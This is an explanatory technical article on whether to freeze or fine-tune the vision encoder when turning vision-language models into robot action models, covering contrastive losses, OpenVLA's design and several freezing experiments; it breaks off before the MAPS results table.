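# Fine-tuning the vision encoder in robot action models and the loss of image-text alignment

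## Contrastive vision encoders and their place in a robot action model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements for a robot. Researchers usually build one from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images, by training it further on recordings of robots at work. The VLM contains an older component, the vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers called feature vectors. In most VLAs, the encoder first learned to match images with their captions.

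A typical VLA is therefore trained in three rounds, first to match images with captions, then to produce text about images, and finally to produce robot actions. The last round can either freeze the encoder or train it with the rest of the model. Robots tend to handle objects worse when the encoder is frozen. But if it is trained, nothing in ordinary robot training keeps its features matched to text, which matters to anyone who wants to read human concepts out of the model.

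VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations. Each demonstration is a recording of one task, often made while a person steers the robot arm. It pairs each camera image with the command the arm received at that moment, and it includes an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate". Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded command more probable given the image and the instruction, without reward or trial and error. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model trained on 970,000 demonstrations, which is a lot for robotics, where the largest manipulation datasets hold between 100,000 and a million examples. Caption datasets hold hundreds of millions of examples, so it makes sense to start from a model already trained on them.

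### How an encoder comes to match text

These encoders are trained by contrastive pretraining. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used this method to train CLIP on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to identify which text belonged to which image in a batch of pairs. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector.

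Take a batch of $N$ pairs. Let $x_i$ be the vector for image $i$ and $y_i$ the vector for its text, both scaled to length 1. The dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is then the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$: it equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A learned positive number $t$ controls how sharply the model reacts to differences in similarity. CLIP's loss is

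$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of all $N$ texts in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for text $i$, out of all $N$ images. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong texts and each text had 32,767 wrong images.

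SigLIP, the encoder in OpenVLA and many other VLAs, uses a variant. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, dropped the competition between texts and turned every possible pairing into a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,s_{ij}\big),\qquad s_{ij}=t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b$$

Here $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and $b$ is a learned offset. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on $b$, but the paper's pseudocode uses the sign above, which also fits the starting values.) False pairs vastly outnumber true ones, so Zhai and colleagues start $t$ at 10 and $b$ at −10. Two unrelated vectors have a cosine near 0, which gives them an initial match probability of about 0.00005.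 In a batch of 32,000, the fraction of pairs that are true is about 0.00003, so training begins close to the right answer for most pairs.

It helps to write out the push that SigLIP's loss exerts on one image vector, meaning the direction in which gradient descent moves it:

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{SigLIP}}}{\partial x_i}=\frac{t}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_{ij}\,\sigma(-z_{ij}s_{ij})\,y_j$$

This is a weighted sum of text vectors. It moves the image vector toward its own text and away from the other texts, with each text weighted by the model's current error on that pair. Without a text encoder there are no $y_j$, so the image vector no longer receives this update.

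Both losses depend on the image and text vectors only through their dot products, so applying the same rotation to all the vectors changes neither loss. Rotating only the image vectors breaks their match with the text vectors, even though it leaves the similarity between any two images unchanged. The match therefore depends on both encoders, and examining the image encoder alone cannot establish it.

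The usual test of the match is zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without training on labelled examples of them. One writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and runs it through the text encoder to get a vector $y_k$ for class $k$. An image with vector $x$ then belongs to class $k$ with probability

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{t\,x\cdot y_k}}{\sum_{l} e^{t\,x\cdot y_l}}$$

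The text vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier that needs no separate training. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 points. *BiCLIP* (2026) explains that SigLIP models use the same softmax at test time. The offset $b$ cancels because it is the same for every class.

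Small differences in cosine decide these tests. CLIP caps $t$ at 100, and at that value a class with cosine 0.28 gets about 55 times the probability of a class with cosine 0.24. Image and text vectors do not coincide even in a well-trained model; *BiCLIP* notes that SigLIP, like CLIP, leaves a gap between the two groups. Training makes the right text closer to an image than the wrong ones, and a modest movement of the image vectors could change that order.

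OpenVLA's other encoder is DINOv2, which Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (*DINOv2*, 2023) trained by self-supervision on a large curated collection of images. The training signal came from the images themselves, without captions or a text encoder. Robot training may well change DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 has no image-text alignment to lose.

### From one image and one instruction to an action

OpenVLA has three parts: a vision encoder with 600 million parameters (SigLIP and DINOv2 together), a small network called the projector, and Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Suppose its camera shows a kitchen sink and the instruction is "put the carrot on the plate".

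OpenVLA feeds each image, at 224 by 224 pixels, to both SigLIP and DINOv2. Both encoders are vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and repeatedly combine information across them. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels give a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 patches. Each encoder produces a feature vector for every patch, called a patch token. OpenVLA then joins the two vectors for each patch end to end ("channel-wise"), producing 256 longer vectors.

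Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) introduced this pairing in *Prismatic VLMs*, which describes the family of VLMs that OpenVLA builds on. In their tests, a VLM with DINOv2 alone read text in images poorly, scoring 12.6% on the TextVQA benchmark against 40.5% with SigLIP. Combining the two improved results by 5–10% on tasks such as locating objects. They attribute these results to DINOv2 supplying low-level spatial detail and SigLIP supplying meaning, though they also note that SigLIP's training data included diagrams and sketches, which DINOv2's lacked. *OpenVLA* credits the pairing for a robot success rate roughly 10 points higher than the same recipe achieved with another VLM, LLaVA. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing, since Prismatic and LLaVA also use different language models.

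Next, the projector maps each of the 256 joined vectors into the space of Llama 2's word embeddings, the vectors by which the language model represents the pieces of text it takes in. The instruction goes through Llama 2's own tokenizer and embedding table. The model places the image tokens in front of the words and processes the whole sequence. In the notation of Karamcheti and colleagues, slightly simplified, the computation is

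$$\text{output}=\mathrm{LM}_\theta\big([F_\psi(V_\omega(\text{image}));\ \mathrm{embed}(\text{instruction})]\big)$$

where $V_\omega$ is the vision encoder, $F_\psi$ the projector, $\mathrm{LM}_\theta$ the language model, and the square brackets with a semicolon mean that one sequence follows the other. The subscripts $\omega$, $\psi$ and $\theta$ stand for the weights of the three parts.

OpenVLA outputs each robot action as seven tokens from its language model's vocabulary. Each token encodes one number: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. For each number, the designers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. If that range were 4 centimetres wide along some axis, a bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres. They then overwrote the 256 least-used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary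 with tokens that stand for the bins. The model predicts the seven tokens one after another, and software turns them back into a command. On a single consumer graphics card, this happens about six times a second.

Robot training minimizes cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct token, on the action tokens only. The gradients that update the vision encoder therefore come only from errors in predicted movements, and they pass back through the language model and the projector to reach it.

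### Two senses of alignment

The VLM's builders kept SigLIP's image encoder and dropped its text encoder, so the text vectors $y_j$ used to train the image encoder do not appear in any later loss.

The language model also does not receive the pooled embedding, the vector that contrastive pretraining compared with text. A pooling head computes this summary of the whole image from the patch tokens after the transformer's last block. Prismatic takes its patch tokens from the penultimate block, following LLaVA, and OpenVLA keeps that choice for both encoders. So the last block and the pooling head contribute nothing to the predicted action and receive no gradient from it. A zero-shot test of OpenVLA's SigLIP after robot training therefore has to pass changed features through a last block and a pooling head that never adapted to them. PaliGemma, an open VLM from Google, instead feeds SigLIP's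 final output tokens to its language model, so the last block does get a gradient whenever the encoder is trainable.

Contrastive pretraining therefore shaped the tokens a VLA uses only as inputs to the pooling head, and never compared them with text directly.

Only the language model combines the instruction with the image. OpenVLA's vision encoder computes the same 256 tokens whether the instruction mentions the carrot or the sponge. In Llama 2, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the image comes first, so the instruction and action tokens must attend to the image rather than the reverse. PaliGemma's image tokens can attend to the prompt, but only within the language model.

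"Alignment" can therefore mean two things in a VLA. *Contrastive alignment* is agreement between the image features and the vectors of the original text encoder, and zero-shot classification or retrieval tests it. *Language-model alignment* is agreement between the visual tokens and the word representations inside the VLA's own language model, which lets the model match "carrot" in an instruction to the orange patches. Papers tend to call both simply "alignment". For instance, Karamcheti and colleagues use "alignment stage" in VLM training to mean training the projector, which concerns the language model and not SigLIP's text encoder.

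Contrastive alignment and language-model alignment can each deteriorate without the other. If robot training holds the encoder fixed, contrastive alignment survives because the same image gives the same features. Language-model alignment can still deteriorate, since the projector and language model change. Conversely, suppose training rotated all the patch tokens and the projector's first layer, which is linear, applied the reverse rotation. The language model would receive the same input as before and the robot would behave identically, but the encoder's features would no longer match the old text encoder. Real training won't produce such an exact cancellation, but the example shows that a drop in zero-shot accuracy is not by itself evidence that the robot has become worse at following instructions.

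### What may have happened to the encoder before robot training

Builders of VLMs and VLAs treat the encoder in one of three ways. *Freezing* holds its weights fixed, so that only other parts learn. *Full fine-tuning* updates all of its weights. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ in place and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 33,000 numbers instead of a million. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can act in, but not the correction's size.

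LoRA corrections can also be limited to part of a model. *Read Before You Use* (2026), a study of visual memory in VLMs, applies LoRA at rank 16 to the language model alone and freezes the vision encoder. A model described as "fine-tuned with LoRA" may therefore have an unchanged vision encoder.

Prismatic froze its vision encoder on the basis of an experiment. Karamcheti and colleagues trained VLMs on the LLaVA v1.5 data mixture, with CLIP as the encoder, and compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders across 12 benchmarks. Fine-tuning made the models significantly worse (p = 0.00381), especially at locating objects. Under their single-stage recipe, accuracy on the question-answering benchmark VQAv2 fell from 77.1% to 73.5%, and on TextVQA from 44.5% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose slightly on VizWiz, a set of questions that includes unanswerable ones. They tentatively suggested that the data might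 be too small or too uniform, or that training a model to generate text might be a poor way to teach it fine visual detail.

Dataset size seems to be a large part of the explanation. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, trained every part of their model, including the SigLIP encoder, on a billion examples, while the LLaVA mixture that Karamcheti and colleagues used for single-stage training has 665,000. Because earlier evidence suggested that such training can damage an encoder, they raised its learning rate slowly from zero to limit the harm from the language model's initially misdirected gradients. In a shorter comparison run of 100 million examples, freezing the encoder made no difference to scores after the model was fine-tuned on each task, but it made the model worse at predicting the answers in pretraining tasks that need spatial understanding. The equal scores after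 fine-tuning are limited evidence that freezing does no harm, because fine-tuning normally updates the encoder too and may let a previously frozen one catch up.

Many other VLMs also train the encoder. *DeepSeek-VL2* (2024) describes training a SigLIP encoder in all three stages, with the language model frozen in the first. Qwen-VL's first stage also freezes the language model and trains the vision encoder on image-text pairs, according to the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). The encoder then has to adapt to the language model's existing representations, which should favour alignment with the language model but does nothing to protect contrastive alignment. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training only the projector at first and then the whole model. The model's developers had also tried training the encoder against a frozen language model, and they suspect that this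 makes the encoder compensate for the language model's weaknesses at the expense of its own perception.

By 2026, whether to freeze or train the vision encoder seems to matter less for VLMs, at least late in training. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compares frozen, trainable and mixed encoders in the post-training of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. When Qwen3-VL-8B was trained in separate stages, average accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.6% across these settings. The Qwen models had already been through extensive multimodal training, so this does not repeat Prismatic's experiment, which began with a CLIP encoder that had not been fine-tuned.

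A study of how robot training changes the encoder needs to compare it with the weights it had when that training began. OpenVLA's SigLIP and DINOv2 enter robot training with their published weights, because Prismatic had frozen them, so any later difference from those weights comes from robot data. In a VLA that starts from PaliGemma, SigLIP has already been trained on a billion examples of captioning, detection and question answering. Comparing that VLA's encoder with the published SigLIP would attribute changes from the VLM stage to robot training, so the fair baseline is PaliGemma's own encoder. OpenVLA's developers knew of Prismatic's result when they set up their robot training, but they found in early trials that it did not hold for robot control.

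## What freezing the vision encoder costs, and why

Those early OpenVLA trials took place at a sink with a WidowX, a small robot arm. They used two existing VLMs from the Prismatic collection, each trained twice on BridgeData V2, a set of demonstrations recorded on the same type of arm. One run froze the vision encoder, and the other trained it along with the rest of the model. The first VLM has SigLIP as its only encoder. The second is a reproduction of LLaVA v1.5, whose original version uses CLIP.

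Two of the tasks were simple. In the other five, the robot had to pick the object that the instruction named, for instance the eggplant or the red bottle. *OpenVLA* gives the following numbers of successes:

| Task | SigLIP, frozen | SigLIP, fine-tuned | LLaVA, frozen | LLaVA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put eggplant into pot | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Put corn on plate | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
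| Five object-choice tasks | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | not run | 11 of 20 |

On the tasks where the developers tested both versions of a model, those with frozen encoders succeeded in 28 of 60 trials (46.7%) and those with fine-tuned encoders in 48 of 60 (80.0%). Much of that gap comes from the LLaVA reproduction, which went from 5 to 18 successes in 20 trials. SigLIP went from 23 to 30 in 40, and its frozen version put the corn on the plate in every trial. The SigLIP result would be weak evidence on its own, because the difference is 17.5 points with a standard error of about 10.

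On the object-choice tasks, SigLIP scored 30% when frozen and 55% when fine-tuned. These scores are weak evidence of whether freezing affects the link between instruction and image, because reaching for the wrong object and fumbling the right one both count as failures.

The developers stopped testing the frozen LLaVA model after two tasks because it performed so badly and moved erratically. The total of 28 in 60 therefore leaves out trials it would probably have failed, and freezing may have hurt performance more than that total shows. They then abandoned frozen encoders and trained all 7 billion parameters of the final model. Neither of the two test models contained DINOv2, so these trials can't show whether DINOv2's features would have worked well for a robot without further training.

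### Freezing an encoder that has already seen robot data

A second comparison in *OpenVLA*, easily confused with the first, concerns adapting a finished VLA to a new robot. The model was a version of OpenVLA with SigLIP as its only vision encoder, and all of it, including the encoder, had already been through large-scale robot training. "Frozen" here means that the encoder kept those robot-trained weights, whereas in the earlier trials it kept SigLIP's published weights.

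The new robot was a Franka Panda arm on a table. The developers fine-tuned the model on 50 demonstrations of putting a carrot in a bowl and 150 of moving a named object onto a plate. They ran 33 trials per method, 22 in-distribution and 11 out-of-distribution (OOD). In the OOD trials, either an eggplant replaced the carrot or the table held three objects that were not in the training data. The two middle columns below combine the paper's per-task results, weighted by the number of trials.

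| What the fine-tuning updated | Trained parameters (millions) | In-distribution | OOD | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,188 | 84.1% | 40.9% | 69.7% |
| Everything except the vision encoder | 6,760 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Last layer and token embeddings | 465 | 36.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| Last layer, token embeddings and vision encoder | 914 | 81.8% | 22.7% | 62.1% |
| LoRA on all linear layers, rank 32 | 98 | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
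| LoRA on all linear layers, rank 64 | 195 | 75.0% | 54.5% | 68.2% |

The overall success rates have standard errors of 6 to 8 points, but the number of trained parameters clearly doesn't explain the pattern. With the encoder frozen, the developers trained 6.8 billion parameters and reached 47.0%. With rank-32 LoRA, they trained about a seventieth as many, including some in the encoder, and reached 68.2%. Training the encoder along with the last layer and the token embeddings doubled the success rate compared with training only those two. Freezing the encoder also saved little memory, reducing use from 163 to 156 gigabytes.

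An encoder already trained on a large collection of robot recordings still needed to change for a new arm, camera and table. *OpenVLA* suggests that the visual features have to adapt to the particular scene. If so, part of the performance loss from freezing recurs with every new installation, however much robot data the encoder has already seen.

Freezing the vision encoder lowered the success rate only in-distribution, from 84.1% to 45.5%. In the out-of-distribution trials, the frozen encoder did slightly better than full fine-tuning. On the plate task with unfamiliar objects, it scored 58.3% against 41.7%. That difference equals one success in six trials, on a scale that gives half a point for touching the right object first, and is far too small to show that freezing helps. However, *MAPS* (2025) reports that freezing the vision encoder generally improved performance.

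### The same comparison on newer models

OpenVLA's trials were small, and the two VLMs differed in more than their encoders. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a more uniform test, turning many VLMs into VLAs with a single recipe. The recipe adds one learned token, the action query, after the image and the instruction. A small network reads the language model's final state for that token and outputs the next few arm movements together. The new parts make up less than 1% of the weights. The model receives one camera image and no reading of the arm's position, so all its information about the current scene passes through the vision encoder.

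Two of their benchmarks, Calvin and SimplerEnv, are relevant here. In Calvin, a simulated tabletop, the model trains in three versions of the scene and is tested in a fourth with different colours. It attempts 1,000 sequences of five tasks, and its score is the average number of tasks completed per sequence. For SimplerEnv, the model trains on the real recordings of BridgeData V2 and then attempts four tasks in simulation, with 24 trials of each.

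The table shows results with all weights trained, with the vision encoder frozen, and with the word embeddings frozen instead. The last column is for a model of the same design that started from random weights.

| Benchmark and model | All trained | Encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvin, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.856 | 2.855 | 3.849 | 1.381 |
| Calvin, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.057 | 2.823 | 3.874 | 1.769 |
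| Calvin, PaliGemma | 3.506 | 0.495 | 3.485 | 1.129 |
| SimplerEnv, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.0% | 24.0% | 46.9% | 15.8% |
| SimplerEnv, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 25.5% | 49.0% | 18.2% |
| SimplerEnv, PaliGemma | 55.3% | 13.3% | 52.3% | 14.5% |

Freezing the encoder roughly halved the success rate of the two Qwen models on SimplerEnv and cut PaliGemma's by three quarters. On Calvin, PaliGemma went from completing three or four tasks per sequence to completing one task in every two sequences. Calvin tests the model in an unfamiliar scene, so freezing also hurts performance in conditions unlike those in the training data, though the few out-of-distribution trials on the Franka arm might have suggested otherwise.

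Freezing the word embeddings serves as a control. It made almost no difference, so holding part of a pretrained model fixed does no harm in itself. This is a fairly weak test, because robot instructions use a small vocabulary and the language model's layers can still adjust to the frozen embeddings, so it doesn't show that the whole language model could be frozen.

The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain the losses either. With its encoder frozen, the 7B Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters, twice as many as the whole 3B model, yet it did much worse than the fully fine-tuned 3B model. Apparently a larger language model can't make up for visual features that don't suit the task.

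More surprisingly, frozen PaliGemma did worse than the same network trained from random weights on robot data alone. The difference on SimplerEnv is within the noise of 96 trials, but the difference on Calvin is not, with frozen PaliGemma scoring 0.495 and the randomly initialized network 1.129. PaliGemma did worse even though its VLM training had included locating objects. The two frozen Qwen encoders did better than a random start. Zhang and colleagues don't isolate why PaliGemma's performance fell so far, and it would be unwise to generalize from the size of that one drop.

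They also report the best result across several checkpoints and several ways of executing the predicted movements. This raises every score somewhat and probably affects the frozen and trained models alike, so it can't explain losses of 20 to 40 points.

Freezing also hurts DINOv2, which learned from images alone, so the problem is not limited to encoders that learned from text at some stage, as all the previous ones did. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy with only 48.9 million parameters, in which a small DINOv2 feeds a network that generates movements, with no VLM in between. The policy succeeds in 97.0% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Freezing DINOv2 lowers success by 19.8 points to 77.2%, close to the 78.1% reached by training the same encoder from random weights. In this system,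 then, DINOv2's pretraining gave almost no benefit unless its weights could adapt.

Chen and colleagues' policy also receives the arm's own position, so the loss from freezing occurs even when vision isn't the model's only source of information about the scene. But the network behind the encoder is very small and may be unable to rework unsuitable features, which a 7-billion-parameter language model might manage. The result also comes from one training seed and a benchmark whose test conditions match the demonstrations. The result fills the gap that OpenVLA's trials left about DINOv2, but in a different kind of system.

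Partial freezing can also reduce a robot's success rate. *Atomic Policy* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning encoders of twelve transformer blocks: updating all twelve, or freezing the lower eight and updating the top four. On a tabletop task, updating all twelve instead of only the top four raised success from 40.0% to 64.0% with CLIP and from 27.5% to 64.0% with DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. Some of the robot's success evidently depended on changes in the lower eight blocks. With full fine-tuning, the two encoders reached the same success rate despite quite different pretraining.

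### What the frozen features might lack

*OpenVLA*'s proposed explanation is that the pretrained encoder may not record the position and shape of objects finely enough for precise movement. This fits how contrastive pretraining works. Matching captions does little to make an encoder preserve fine spatial detail, because "a carrot on a plate" matches an image wherever the plate stands. Closing a gripper on the carrot, however, may require its position to within a centimetre. If the camera's view is 64 centimetres wide and divided into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each patch is 4 centimetres wide, so a position accurate to one centimetre has to come from the feature vectors themselves and not just from their places in the grid.

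Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *VEGA*. They used FiT3D, a version of DINOv2 further trained on 3D reconstructions of indoor scenes, with no robot data. Its features for a scene are more consistent across viewpoints. They trained four VLAs on BridgeData V2 within the OpenVLA framework, using either ordinary DINOv2 or FiT3D as the encoder, each both frozen and trainable. They then fine-tuned each model and tested it on moving a playing card. FiT3D did substantially better than DINOv2 whether or not the encoder was frozen, and freezing FiT3D made a negligible difference, so even the frozen FiT3D outperformed a DINOv2 that could learn from robot data.

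This result is roughly what one would expect if freezing hurts because the encoder lacks geometric information, but it comes from only one task. FiT3D's extra training also used indoor scenes, which are closer to the places where robots work, so the benefit may not come from 3D structure alone.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Karamcheti and colleagues credited DINOv2 with supplying the spatial detail that SigLIP lacks, yet Chen and colleagues lost nearly 20 points when they froze DINOv2. In an experiment on BridgeData V2 alone, OpenVLA's developers removed DINOv2 from the model, and success fell from 45.6% to 40.6%, a drop smaller than the standard error of either figure. However, OpenVLA's normal training updates the encoder, so SigLIP may have learned the missing detail from the robot data.

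Higher image resolution doesn't help either. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Calvin comparison with images of 512 by 512 and 768 by 768 pixels instead of 224 by 224. With the encoder frozen, the 3B Qwen model's score fell from 2.855 to 2.749 and then to 2.715, while with everything trained it stayed between 3.83 and 3.86. So low resolution is not the bottleneck, although a frozen encoder could still discard fine detail from a sharp image.

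### Simulated images or unsuitable features

Another possible cause is that the images are simulated. Both Calvin and LIBERO consist of computer-rendered tabletops, which are rare in VLM pretraining data, so an encoder may need training just to process them well.

That could contribute to the losses on those two benchmarks, but it can't be the main cause everywhere. OpenVLA's developers trained and tested on real images and still found a large loss. SimplerEnv tests in simulation, but the training images, from BridgeData V2, are real. Fine-tuning the encoder on them therefore gives it no obvious advantage over a frozen one in handling simulated images, yet freezing still cut the success rate by 45% or more.

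Zhang and colleagues favour a different explanation. They think that features which suit answering questions about an image are not the features which suit choosing a movement. To test this, they inserted an extra round of training between the VLM and the VLA, using Qwen3-VL-4B:

1. They converted the recorded movements in BridgeData V2 into discrete tokens and trained the VLM to predict them as if answering a question. They did this once with the vision encoder frozen and once with it trainable.
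2. They turned the resulting VLMs, along with the original, into VLAs by their usual recipe, training on BridgeData V2. Here again they tried both a frozen and a trainable encoder.
3. They tested all six VLAs on SimplerEnv.

| Extra round before VLA training | Encoder frozen in VLA training | Encoder trained in VLA training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Action prediction, encoder frozen | 28.0% | 56.3% |
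| Action prediction, encoder trained | 45.7% | 59.4% |

In the middle column, teaching the language model to predict actions before VLA training barely changed the result when the encoder was left alone (27.6% to 28.0%). Training the encoder on the same task as well raised the result to 45.7%, even though the encoder then stayed frozen throughout VLA training. This recovers 18.1 of the 28.7 points lost by freezing the original encoder instead of training it with the policy.

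So a frozen encoder can work considerably better if its weights already reflect robot actions. The experiment also counts against simulated images as the main cause, since the extra round used only real ones. Over 96 trials, chance would not readily produce a difference of 18 points. It could readily produce the 3.1-point difference in the last column, where the VLA training itself already gave the encoder the same kind of supervision.

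The experiment can't separate the effect of action supervision from that of exposure to robot scenes. The encoder that improved had been trained on BridgeData V2's images as well as its actions, and the VLA was then trained on the same images. The improvement may have come mainly from adapting to that arm and those kitchens. One could test this by training the encoder on the same images with another task, such as captioning, then freezing it and comparing the results.

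Zhang and colleagues come close to such a test elsewhere in their study. Before turning Qwen2.5-VL into a VLA, they fine-tuned it on several sets of spatial and robotics questions, including one they generated partly from BridgeData V2. The extra training improved the 3B model's pointing by about 20% and its score on a spatial benchmark by about 15%, but on Calvin none of the resulting VLAs beat the one built from the original model. Better spatial question answering didn't seem to carry over to control in these VLAs, but their encoders had also been trained on robot data after the fine-tuning. That may have erased any benefit, and even action prediction gave almost no advantage under those conditions. The tests leave open whether a frozen encoder would have benefited.

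The frozen features may lack details the robot needs, or they may contain those details in a form that the rest of the model can't readily use. The jump to 45.7% is consistent with both explanations, because training the encoder to predict actions would fix either problem. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as a mismatch with the "fine-grained representations" that manipulation requires, which could refer to either problem.

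The explanation can't be specific to question answering either, because Chen and colleagues found that DINOv2 also does badly when frozen. It seems more plausible that any pretraining without robot actions leaves features that need further adjustment for control.

### Comparing features with movements

In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this suitability directly. Their score, S², is high when situations that produce similar features in the model also call for similar movements. Sensorimotor alignment compares a model's features with recorded robot movements, so it is separate from the two senses of alignment that concern text.

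Xie and colleagues take one image and the instruction from each of $N$ recorded episodes, run them through the model and average the resulting token features into one vector $z_i$ for each episode $i$. They also take the next $h$ steps of the recording, which give the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper. The distance between two episodes in the model's features is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. They measure the distance between movements with dynamic time warping, which matches up the steps of two trajectories even if one is faster than the other.

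Each episode then has two sets of $k=10$ nearest neighbours, $\mathcal{N}_{\text{sensory}}(i)$ according to the model's features and $\mathcal{N}_{\text{motor}}(i)$ according to the movements. The simplest measure of agreement is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$m_{\text{NN}}=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathcal{N}_{\text{sensory}}(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_{\text{motor}}(i)\big|$$

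If three of an episode's ten neighbours by features are also among its ten neighbours by movement, that episode contributes 0.3. The published score refines this. Let $K_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of $z_i$ and $z_j$, and let $L_{ij}$ be 1 if episode $j$ is one of the ten motor neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$S^2=\frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}}$$

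Here $A$ keeps only the entries for neighbours that its two matrices share, sets the rest to zero, and measures the statistical dependence between the resulting matrices. The denominator normalizes this value much as in a correlation coefficient, although S² isn't guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1.

Across 12 VLAs, S² had a correlation of 0.72 with success on SimplerEnv. Xie and colleagues followed the *VLM4VLA* recipe to train two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on BridgeData V2, one with a frozen vision encoder and one with a trainable one. They then computed S² on 6,000 episodes from DROID, a dataset recorded on a different robot. With $h=7$, S² was 0.0144 for the frozen version and 0.0245 for the trainable one, a difference of 41%. The frozen version's success on SimplerEnv was also 40% lower. Its S² was lower at all ten trajectory lengths tested, by 38% for single steps and by 49% for trajectories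 of 220 steps.

Xie and colleagues conclude that training the encoder improves performance by bringing the model's features closer to the structure of movement. The falls in S² and success are almost equal, but that is probably a coincidence, because Zhang and colleagues' figures imply a 50% fall in success for the same model and benchmark. The comparison also involves just one pair of models, taken at different points in training (10,000 steps for the trained encoder and 30,000 for the frozen one) because Xie and colleagues chose the most successful checkpoint of each. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they haven't yet shown that raising S² during training makes a robot perform better.

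A further complication is that the S² scores of 0.0245 and 0.0144 come from the output of the language model, several billion parameters after the vision encoder. The paper's appendix reports that, under the same settings, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.0188 at the language model's output and 0.0241 at the vision encoder's before any robot training. Robot training with a frozen encoder therefore lowered the score at the language model's output from 0.0188 to 0.0144.

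A frozen encoder keeps its weights, so its own output should still score about 0.0241, nearly as much as the fully trained model scores at the end. By this measure, the frozen encoder had enough movement-related structure, but that structure was lost somewhere in the language model, which had adapted to robot data while the encoder could not. This is more consistent with the frozen features holding useful information in a hard-to-use form than with their lacking it.

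S² is too coarse to settle whether the missing-detail explanation is right, though. Averaging all the tokens into one vector discards most of the information about where things are, which is the kind of information the explanation concerns. Two encoders could therefore score the same even if only one locates a carrot precisely enough to grasp it.

Xie and colleagues also applied S² to 14 frozen encoders from an earlier benchmark, which used demonstrations to train a policy on each encoder's features. S² correlated with success at 0.68 when the policies had the fewest demonstrations, usually one per task, but at only 0.24 when they had the most. They suggest that a policy with more examples can compensate for weaker features. If so, freezing should reduce success less as robot data grows. But BridgeData V2 holds 53,192 episodes, and the VLAs that Zhang and colleagues trained on it with frozen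 encoders still lost between 45% and 76% of their success rate.

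## Cases in which freezing the vision encoder helps

Most of the evidence that freezing can help comes from *MAPS*, a November 2025 paper from a team at Georgia Tech, accepted to CVPR 2026. The team froze different parts of two VLAs and compared the results with full fine-tuning to learn which parts should stay close to their original weights.

The two VLAs were MiniVLA-OFT, a small relative of OpenVLA, and VLA-Adapter (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Both use DINOv2 and SigLIP, as OpenVLA does, but their language models have only 0.5 billion parameters. They also output several movements at once as continuous numbers, instead of one token at a time. According to the conference slides for *MAPS*, the team trained directly from the VLMs, without first training on a large robot dataset. The frozen encoders in this study had therefore never learned from robot actions.

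### Freezing one encoder or both

The team trained MiniVLA-OFT on recordings from BridgeData V2 and tested it on SimplerEnv's four simulated tasks. The out-of-distribution (OOD) tests placed familiar tasks in new surroundings, used new objects of familiar kinds, or used new kinds of object. The table gives success rates in percent.

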